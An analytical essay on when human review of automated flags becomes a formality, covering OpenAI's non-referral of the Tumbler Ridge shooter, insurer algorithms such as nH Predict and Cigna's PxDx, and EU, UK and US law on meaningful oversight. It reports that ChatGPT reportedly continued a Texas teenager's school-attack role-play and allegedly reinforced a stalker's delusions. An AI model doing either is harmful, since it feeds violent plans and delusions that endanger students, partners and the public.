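OpenAI's test required a threat to be both credible and imminent. Even if a reviewer in June 2025 had known that Van Rootselaar would attack a school the following February, the reviewer would have called the threat credible but not imminent in the ordinary sense of the word, and the case would still have failed. Training reviewers to read more carefully does not fix this problem, because the rule itself excludes cases that should pass.

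An imminence test is suited to deciding whether to send officers to someone's door tonight, and it keeps the police from investigating everyone who has typed a violent fantasy. But when someone seems dangerous over a longer period, the only action it leaves a company is a ban.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She said that under the revised protocol, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. If so, the old threshold was the reason OpenAI did not refer the account at the time.

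However, OpenAI made that statement knowing how the case had ended, and almost any reviewer who knew that would refer it. A fairer test would mix the June conversations with other old cases, remove the names, and give them all to reviewers who had not heard of any of the cases. If most of those reviewers referred the Tumbler Ridge case and closed most of the harmless ones, the company could reasonably credit the new criteria.

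O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which seems to put the start of that work before the shooting. Van Rootselaar's banned account was already in OpenAI's records, and the company might have found it in time if it had reviewed its old bans for violence under the new criteria. That would have depended on when the criteria took effect and how many bans there were to review. Bank of America searched its old alerts after lowering its threshold, but O'Leary did not describe a similar search at OpenAI in the letter. If a looser threshold applies only to new flags, reviewers don't reconsider the cases that fell short of the old one.

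### Who decided

Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had earlier told the public that a case could go to the police if a human reviewer determined that the user was an imminent threat to others. In the Tumbler Ridge case, according to the Journal, people who wanted a referral had to persuade senior managers and failed.

Accounts differ on which managers made the decision. The province of British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled the safety team. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), this allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm the newspaper's reporting. Teachers and students who are also suing allege that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, made the decision. Jason Kwon, the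 chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports.

Late in 2026 Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, gave evidence to a British public inquiry into the 2024 murders of three girls in Southport. He said that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls about referrals, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. (HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and its article gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so the official transcript would be better evidence.)

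Adding a second decision-maker can change the effective threshold for referral even if the written one stays the same. Suppose a reviewer would refer 80% of real threats and 10% of harmless cases, and a senior manager has the same standard but makes mistakes independently of the reviewer.

| Rule for calling the police | Real threats referred | Harmless cases referred |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides alone | 80% | 10% |
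| Both must agree | 64% | 1% |
| Either is enough | 96% | 19% |

A company that lets managers veto referrals will send the police to far fewer innocent people but will miss more threats. It may want that tradeoff, because referral is a serious step and a reviewer who has spent days reading disturbing messages may overestimate the threat. But if managers see only the cases that reviewers want to refer, they can correct false positives but not false negatives.

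Who holds the veto also matters, because a lawyer may worry first about a wrongful disclosure, while an investigator may worry first about failing to report an attack. Both concerns are reasonable, but an organisation that always gives the same department the final decision has in effect chosen which of these two mistakes it would rather risk.

### The second account

Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it didn't connect the two accounts. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second one only after her name became public, and that it then passed the account to the police.

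This failure occurred at the first step, detection, and it makes the June decision look worse. OpenAI might have defended a ban without a referral as a way to stop helping her while avoiding an unnecessary police visit. But once she was back on ChatGPT, the ban no longer stopped OpenAI from helping her, and nobody who could have watched her in other ways had heard about the risk.

A company can easily overlook that a ban also ends the conversations that would have shown whether the user was becoming more dangerous. Leaving the account open would have been a poor alternative, since ChatGPT could have gone on helping her. But a company that bans a user because it fears violence, and tells nobody, can no longer monitor her conversations and gives no one else the chance to watch her. Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* reports that victims' families allege she continued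 her conversations on the second account. The contents of those conversations are not public.

O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags violence.

### A backlog of months

The Observer, a British newspaper, and its owner Tortoise reported a failure at an earlier stage. A former OpenAI investigator, speaking anonymously, said the company had a months-long backlog and no round-the-clock team. In one case, a teenager gave a date for an attack, and staff read his conversation only after that date had passed.

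If this account is right, nobody had the chance to decide whether the teenager's case met the threshold for referral to the police while it could still matter, so even the lowest threshold would have made no difference.

The number of people doing this work is uncertain, somewhere between 12 and 60, and the difference affects how many could be on duty around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Twelve people could keep fewer than three on duty, and 60 could keep about 14. If the team worked only from nine to five on weekdays, nobody would be on duty for about three-quarters of the week, and a flag raised at six on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning.

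Night shifts alone would not clear a months-long backlog, because spreading the same reviewers over more hours of the day shortens the wait for the most urgent cases but does not increase the total hours of review.

A test of whether a threat is imminent works poorly when the backlog is long. If reviewers take the oldest case first and the queue is two months long, they will be too late for every attack planned to happen within two months of being flagged. Reviewers can read urgent cases in time only if the software moves them to the front, and a stated date is one of the easier signs of urgency for software to find.

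In the Tumbler Ridge case, Van Rootselaar's conversations, the review and the ban all took place in June 2025, so the backlog did not delay every case by months. This is consistent with the former investigator's account, because the backlog may have built up at another time, or the software may have ranked her case as urgent and the teenager's as routine.

One anonymous person's account is limited evidence. The investigator would have seen the queue directly, but may have left before the company changed its procedures and might remember the worst cases most clearly. OpenAI could settle most of the question by publishing how long flags wait for review, including the longest waits. Its April description of the process gives neither waiting times nor staff numbers.

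As at Bank of America, a looser threshold also requires more staff. Otherwise, a change meant to prevent another attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge could delay the review of another teenager's case.

### A reviewer who restored an account

A California woman's lawsuit describes a third kind of failure, in which a human reviewer restored a dangerous user's account. Her former partner had used ChatGPT for months and developed delusions that, she says, the chatbot reinforced. OpenAI flagged him as a threat and shut his account. She alleges that a member of the safety staff reviewed the account the next day and restored it, even though its conversation titles included "Violence list expansion" and the logs listed specific targets.

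According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, the woman reported him to OpenAI herself that November. The company told her the report was serious and that it would investigate, but she heard nothing more. Police arrested the man in January on charges including four counts of making bomb threats, and a court found him unfit to stand trial.

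If her account is accurate, the software was right and the reviewer made things worse by overriding it. The complaint as reported doesn't show whether the reviewer failed to open the conversations or read them and took them for fiction. OpenAI also received an outside warning of a kind its software could not have produced, because the woman knew the man and could have told a reviewer which names on a list belonged to real people.

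### Reasons not to call the police

In summer 2025, staff from several OpenAI departments met to discuss about ten cases and decide what should justify a referral to the police. The newspaper Mint, summarising a later Wall Street Journal report, says that investigators wanted to notify the police far more often than the company's usual 15 to 30 times a year. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly in line with Altman's views. The company said that referring too many people could also do harm, for instance if officers turn up unannounced and distress a young person and their family.

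Thousands of American school districts use software that scans what students write on school accounts and can immediately alert school officials and the police. Educators credit it with saving lives, but Fortune (2025) reported on police arresting students over jokes. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites public records showing that software flagged students who had visited pages containing the Book of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*. OpenAI has people review flagged conversations before referring any to the police, which should prevent such crude mistakes, but mistakes would remain in harder cases, where the words are violent and the reviewer has to guess what the writer meant.

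ChatGPT has so many users that even a very low error rate could harm many people. With 500 million users, one mistaken referral per million users each year would send police to 500 homes. Some of those visits would go badly, particularly if the user was ill or frightened. People who expect the police to read their chats may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it might have persuaded to seek help. This effect seems plausible, but no published account of OpenAI's referrals measures it.

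Two of the cases at the meeting involved teenagers. OpenAI had contacted the police about a student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not contact the police about a boy in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his school and uploaded a map of the building and photographs of himself holding a gun. ChatGPT reportedly continued the role-play with him. Employees know of no violence he has committed since.

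The outcome of the Texas case is weak evidence of whether the risk was worth reporting, since the company's judgment of Van Rootselaar could also have seemed right until February 2026. The strongest criticism of the Texas decision is that the boy had disclosed a place and what looked like a weapon. In the company's defence, he called it a fantasy, and teenagers have violent fantasies far more often than they act on them.

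British Columbia says privacy did not legally prevent OpenAI from warning the police about Van Rootselaar. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the company's privacy policy for users outside the US and Europe already allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require OpenAI to do so. The company therefore had to weigh privacy against the danger, and the dispute is over how much weight privacy deserved.

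OpenAI can also alert people other than the police. When its reviewers find signs of acute distress, it may notify parents who have linked their account to their child's. In April 2026 it was preparing a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. These alerts disturb a family less than an unannounced police visit, but someone must have set them up beforehand, and a parent may be among the people in danger, as Van Rootselaar's mother was.

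### Two hundred referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The earlier rate of 15 to 30 a year works out to about four to eight a quarter, so the rate has risen at least 25-fold if both figures count the same thing. They may not, because the earlier figure comes from people who spoke to the Journal and the newer one comes from OpenAI.

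OpenAI said its law enforcement referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests, which agencies received them, or how many conversations they came from.

The increase almost certainly reflects a lower threshold, which does not imply better judgement. In an invented example, investigators examine 10,000 cases in a quarter, 100 of which are real threats. Their ability to distinguish real threats from the other cases is measured by d′, from signal detection theory.

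| Investigators | Real threats referred | Harmless people referred | Total referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, d′ of 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Lower threshold, d′ of 2 | 44 | 156 | 200 |
| Lower threshold, d′ of 3 | 77 | 123 | 200 |

The investigators in the second row are no better at recognising threats than those in the first. They catch 39 more threats, but also send the police to 154 more harmless people, about four for each additional threat. Many people would accept that tradeoff if the threats were school shootings. The investigators in the third row are better at recognising threats and catch almost twice as many as those in the second, but a company that published only its total number of referrals to the police would report 200 in both cases.

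The total could also have risen because more people used ChatGPT, the software flagged more conversations, or staff cleared old cases. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to publish the number of flags and investigations along with the referrals, and ask the police what they found. Even then, if no attack followed a police visit, officers might have stopped a plot or questioned someone harmless.

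OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, which puts his arrest around 20 June. OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter began, so it is not one of the 200.

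The farmer denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission weakened the referral, because the police had to judge the case with less context than OpenAI's reviewers had. The replies can show whether the user or the chatbot introduced an idea, and whether the user was answering prompts in a story.

The company already publishes regular figures on other subjects. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, compared with roughly two violence referrals a day in the third quarter. The gap may be partly because software can match known abusive images against stored fingerprints, but there are no such fingerprints for threats, so someone has to decide what each writer meant.

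OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. According to Rijo, OpenAI has not committed to including referral counts by country, the number of bans or any other specific measure of how well reviewers judge cases.

### What the lawsuits may establish

Families and survivors filed seven lawsuits in April 2026, and teachers, students and a principal filed more on 2 September. OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026) reports 37 lawsuits in California, which may or may not include the first seven. British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. They want damages, including the cost of a new school, and an order changing how ChatGPT handles conversations that could lead to violence.

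The April cases were still under way in September, and OpenAI had not yet responded to the province's complaint when Tom's Hardware described it. The claims about who overruled whom, and why, are allegations, as is the claim in the September suits that OpenAI put its reputation ahead of people's lives, which Kwon has rejected. OpenAI has acknowledged the flag, the human review, the ban, the lack of a referral and the second account.

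Altman also apologised to the town in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. In apologising, he conceded that the company should have called the police. But the apology does not establish that the company had a legal duty to call, or that a call would have prevented the deaths. The plaintiffs will probably have to argue both points.

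The most important evidence is still private. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI gave the chat logs to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting but refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province has asked the court to order their release. With the logs, outsiders could judge whether the June conversations fell short of the old threshold or whether managers misapplied it. They would also need the company's internal messages to find out who made the decision.

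## When does human approval become a formality, and what does the law require?

OpenAI's staff read Van Rootselaar's conversations but did not have the final say on calling the police. Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. That doctor does have the final say, but may never open the file.

A person's approval adds something to the software's decision only if four conditions hold. The reviewer needs enough time to read what the decision depends on. She needs enough information to reach her own view, which usually means evidence beyond the software's output. She also needs the authority to change the outcome, and she must be able to disagree without losing a bonus, a good rating or her job.

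Failing one test can be enough to make approval a formality. Poland's employment advisers had the authority to override their algorithm, but some of their managers discouraged them from doing so. A reviewer who passes all four tests can still be wrong. The bail judges were free to overrule their algorithm, and most made worse decisions when they did.

### Frances Walter's 17 days

In 2019, Frances Walter, 85, entered a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. A program called nH Predict estimated she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying for her care. Her medical notes from that June rated her pain at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated her case in a 2023 series, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*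 page reprints.

Walter had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of the US government's insurance for older people. Her insurer had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing home care. Its nH Predict software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of 6 million earlier patients, then estimates how long the patient will need to stay.

A NaviHealth medical director reviewed Walter's case two days before the denial and concluded that she had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria, citing the 16.6-day estimate. That estimate was based on other patients, so it could not show whether Walter could dress herself on day 17, and her medical notes indicated that she could not.

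More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was owed payment for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

Security Health Plan declined to discuss her case, citing privacy law. NaviHealth said it used the tool as a guide to the care a patient might need, not to decide coverage. The records do not show what the medical director would have decided without the estimate, and one denial that matches a forecast could be a coincidence. But STAT later found that NaviHealth told its care coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm projected.

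### A target of 3%, then 1%

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020, after Walter's denial. Under its ownership, case managers gathered a patient's records, ran nH Predict and recommended either more care or a denial. A physician made the final decision.

Internal documents STAT obtained show that in 2022 NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping nursing home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with a combined projection of 100 days could stay no more than 101 days in total.

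One case manager had 27 patients. If nH Predict projected 17 days for each, or 459 days in total, a 1% target would allow fewer than five extra days for all 27 patients combined. The 3% target would have allowed nearly 14.

A case manager can meet a group target without shortening anyone's necessary care if the projections are right on average, because patients who recover early will balance those who need longer. But if patients need 10% more time than projected, those 27 people together need 46 extra days, and the case manager can meet the target only by ending care for some who still need it. Whether the target is fair therefore depends on how accurate the projections are, and NaviHealth had published no study of their accuracy.

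Past stays may also be a poor guide to need. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. Software that learns from their stays will count those departures as recoveries.

The 2023 target included short stays, such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital. If a patient relapsed after 5 of her 17 projected days, the 12 unused days would apparently count in the case manager's favour and could make it easier to keep another patient in care.

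Former case managers said they risked discipline, including dismissal, if they missed the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so her dismissal doesn't show whether NaviHealth would have fired someone for missing the length-of-stay target alone.

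Case managers were also short of time. The case manager with 27 patients had 40 during one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves an hour per patient to gather records, attend meetings and call the family. The case manager told STAT that doing all of this properly was impossible.

The physicians who made the final decisions may have lacked the information they needed. In 2021, employees complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations to continue care, including in several cases where patients still needed intravenous drugs. A supervisor answered that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If that was accurate, the physician was overruling staff who knew more about the patients. A senior clinical manager at NaviHealth said the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

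NaviHealth also sent some requests for nursing home care straight to physicians, including most requests for people who already lived in nursing homes. Front-line staff could not approve them. Employees said the physicians nearly always refused, so escalation, which is meant to give difficult cases a more expert review, had become a route to denial. NaviHealth disputed this and said the cases were complex enough to need a physician. It also said it did not know its denial rates, which would have helped settle the dispute. It lifted these restrictions in November 2023.

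UnitedHealth said NaviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor encouraged employees to do so. It said medical directors made every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson described the 1% target as one of several measures, based on company-wide data, and said the company did not apply it to individual patients.

The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence that managers enforced it harshly comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. Even a mild target, though, pushes a reviewer toward denial if she has to explain every extra day but never a denial.

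### 1.2 seconds per denial

Cigna, another large US insurer, used a simpler system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It listed the diagnoses for which Cigna considered each test or treatment acceptable. If a claim's diagnosis was not listed for that test or treatment, the software marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off on such claims in batches.

The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

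At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If doctors had spent five minutes on each, they would have needed 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for those two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, about one week's work at the average speed.

Some claims may have been reviewed carefully, but the average is too low for many reviews to have been careful. If one claim in 100 had received a five-minute review, those reviews alone would have raised the average to three seconds.

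If ProPublica's account is right, the four tests clearly show that the doctors' approval was a formality. The doctors lacked the time for a review, and they lacked the information because they did not see the patient's records. They had formal authority but no basis for using it. Cigna also sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. ProPublica did not report that Cigna punished slow doctors, so the evidence of a penalty is weaker than at NaviHealth.

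Cigna didn't read the files because reviewing them was expensive. Former executives said that the usual review by a nurse and a doctor could bring the cost of processing a denial to a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials and save about $2.4 million a year. That is about $135 per denial, less than a proper review would have cost, so the change would save money only if nobody read the claims.

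Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, which Cigna had expected only 5% of patients to do. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the records and found the test medically necessary.

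Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and denied nobody care, because the patients had already had their tests. The last point is fair, although some of them then had to pay. The most persuasive witness on whether anyone read the claims is Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx. He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, but still said that no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

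### What successful appeals can show

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth allege that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from this lawsuit, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

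Out of 1,000 denials, that would mean two appeals and about 1.8 reversals. These figures don't show how many of the other 998 denials were wrong. As with Meta's appeals, reversals reveal only the mistakes that someone contested, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

A 2026 report by the US health department's inspector general, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, gives a firmer minimum for the share of denials that were wrong. The 19 insurers it examined denied 12% of requests for nursing home admission in June 2024. Patients and their care providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed, according to a summary by PALTmed (2026), a medical association for nursing home care. Insurers therefore reversed about 17 of every 100 denials. If every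 reversal corrected a mistake, between 17% and 99% of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the 82 that nobody appealed were also mistakes.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the insurers reversed 97% of appealed denials for requests that naviHealth handled. This figure concerns admission, while the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about when a stay should end. Some reversals may have followed new documents that the first reviewer did not have. In those cases the review would still have failed the information test, but the reviewer's judgement would not be at fault.

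### The lawsuits in 2026

Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict to end or refuse coverage without regard to patients' medical needs. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of their claims, but he let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

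Those two claims depend on the insurer's promise, in its coverage documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The central question in the case is therefore whether people actually made those decisions.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs access to much of the relevant evidence (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, on its internal AI Review Board, and on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who made recommendations about care. The staff documents could show whether employees were penalized for disagreeing. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code or underlying data, which will make it harder for the plaintiffs to test the projections' accuracy.

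The magistrate judge also cited a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase does not isolate the algorithm's effect, because naviHealth also introduced its own rules about who could approve a request.

UnitedHealth calls the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise", and the court left that question for later in the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients and set the trial-ready date at around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the court postponed an expert deadline and asked the parties to propose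 further extensions, and Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on 18 September. UnitedHealth changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

The plaintiffs suing Cigna also say its policies falsely promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna answered that the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it, and called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty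 Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members. Neither court has yet decided whether human review at these companies was genuine.

### The moral crumple zone

When a company says that its doctors make every decision, it also makes those doctors responsible for every mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame when a system they could hardly control fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

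One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but Elish argues that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

After the Tempe crash, Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Uber had removed the second operator and rarely checked the recordings, but the driver could have watched the road.

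The same is true of Cigna's medical directors. They did not design PxDx, yet their names were on the denial letters, and ProPublica published several of the names with the number of claims each had denied. But a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds knows she hasn't read them, and she could refuse to sign. NaviHealth's case managers had less control. Lynch said families screamed at her, and she told them she was only a messenger and a physician would decide.

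The patients in both lawsuits are suing the companies, not the doctors, so individuals have not borne the legal blame. Elish's point is still useful for designing a review process, because naming a responsible person without giving her time, information or protection changes who gets blamed for an error but does little to prevent it.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and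 contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data.

Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if someone routinely applies the software's result without any real influence over it. Paying an employee to click "approve" therefore doesn't change how the decision is classified. The reviewer has to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

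In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled out another possible way around the law in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a debt. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

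The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 because the lender made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision, if the software's output largely determines what she decides.

If a European insurer drew strongly on a vendor's estimate of how long a patient should stay in care, the estimate might also count as a decision. But the Court did not say how strong that reliance must be, and a high agreement rate would not settle the question by itself.

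### The EU AI Act

Article 22 protects the person affected, while the EU's AI Act regulates the system and the people who run it. The Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

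- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Experiments suggest that awareness is not enough, since wrong advice misled physicians who had just completed 20 hours of training.

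Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define "support", but it could include enough colleagues to share the work. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

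These duties do not apply yet. Under an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, they will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

They might not cover a European version of PxDx either. The high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and public authorities' decisions about benefits and health services, but it does not expressly include a private insurer's refusal to pay a claim.

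### The UK and the American states

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The government can set out in regulations what does and does not count as meaningful.

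The UK now allows solely automated decisions more widely, as long as people can learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, so a British health insurer would have a strong reason to argue that its reviewers' involvement was meaningful.

Since January 2024, US federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that software may help predict the length of a stay, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending payment and a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

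Several states have passed rules for other insurers. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and it bars AI tools from denying care on that ground. Texas prohibits automated systems from making such a denial, even in part.

Arizona's HB 2175 took effect on 1 July 2026. Before an insurer refuses a claim or a request for approval on grounds of medical necessity, its medical director must review the case individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This seems to rule out signing denials in batches of 50. The restriction on relying on recommendations applies equally to those from a nurse.

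Federal law generally prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, which is why Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth. For the same reason, Arizona's HB 2175 would probably not have protected Frances Walter even if she had lived there in 2026. Federal law also exempts employer-funded plans from state insurance rules, and these plans cover most Americans who get insurance through work.

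### Rules without numbers

Compared with the four tests, these laws have a consistent gap.

| Rule | Enough time | Enough information | Authority to disagree | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Not specified | Reviewer should consider all relevant data | Reviewer must be able to change the decision | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not specified, unless "support" covers it | Overseer must be able to interpret the output | Overseer must be able to reverse the output | Not specified |
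| UK test | Depends on "meaningful" | Depends on "meaningful" | Depends on "meaningful" | Not specified |
| Medicare Advantage rules | No minimum | Insurer must consider the individual's circumstances | A clinician must reassess the patient | Not specified |
| Arizona HB 2175 | No minimum | Director must review each case individually | Director must use independent judgement | Not specified |

The laws deal mostly with the information and authority reviewers have. But the clearest failure in the reports about Cigna was that reviewers had too little time, and in those about NaviHealth it was that they faced consequences for disagreeing with the algorithm.

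None of these rules sets a general staffing level, a minimum time for a review or a maximum error rate for reviewers. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to a staffing rule. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement has exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

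The time limits in American law are maximums. California gives health plans five business days to decide most requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. Patients need such deadlines, but a short-staffed insurer can meet them by reading faster, and they don't prevent a review of 1.2 seconds.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. That figure describes only the software, so a deployer could comply without measuring how many of the software's mistakes its reviewers catch.

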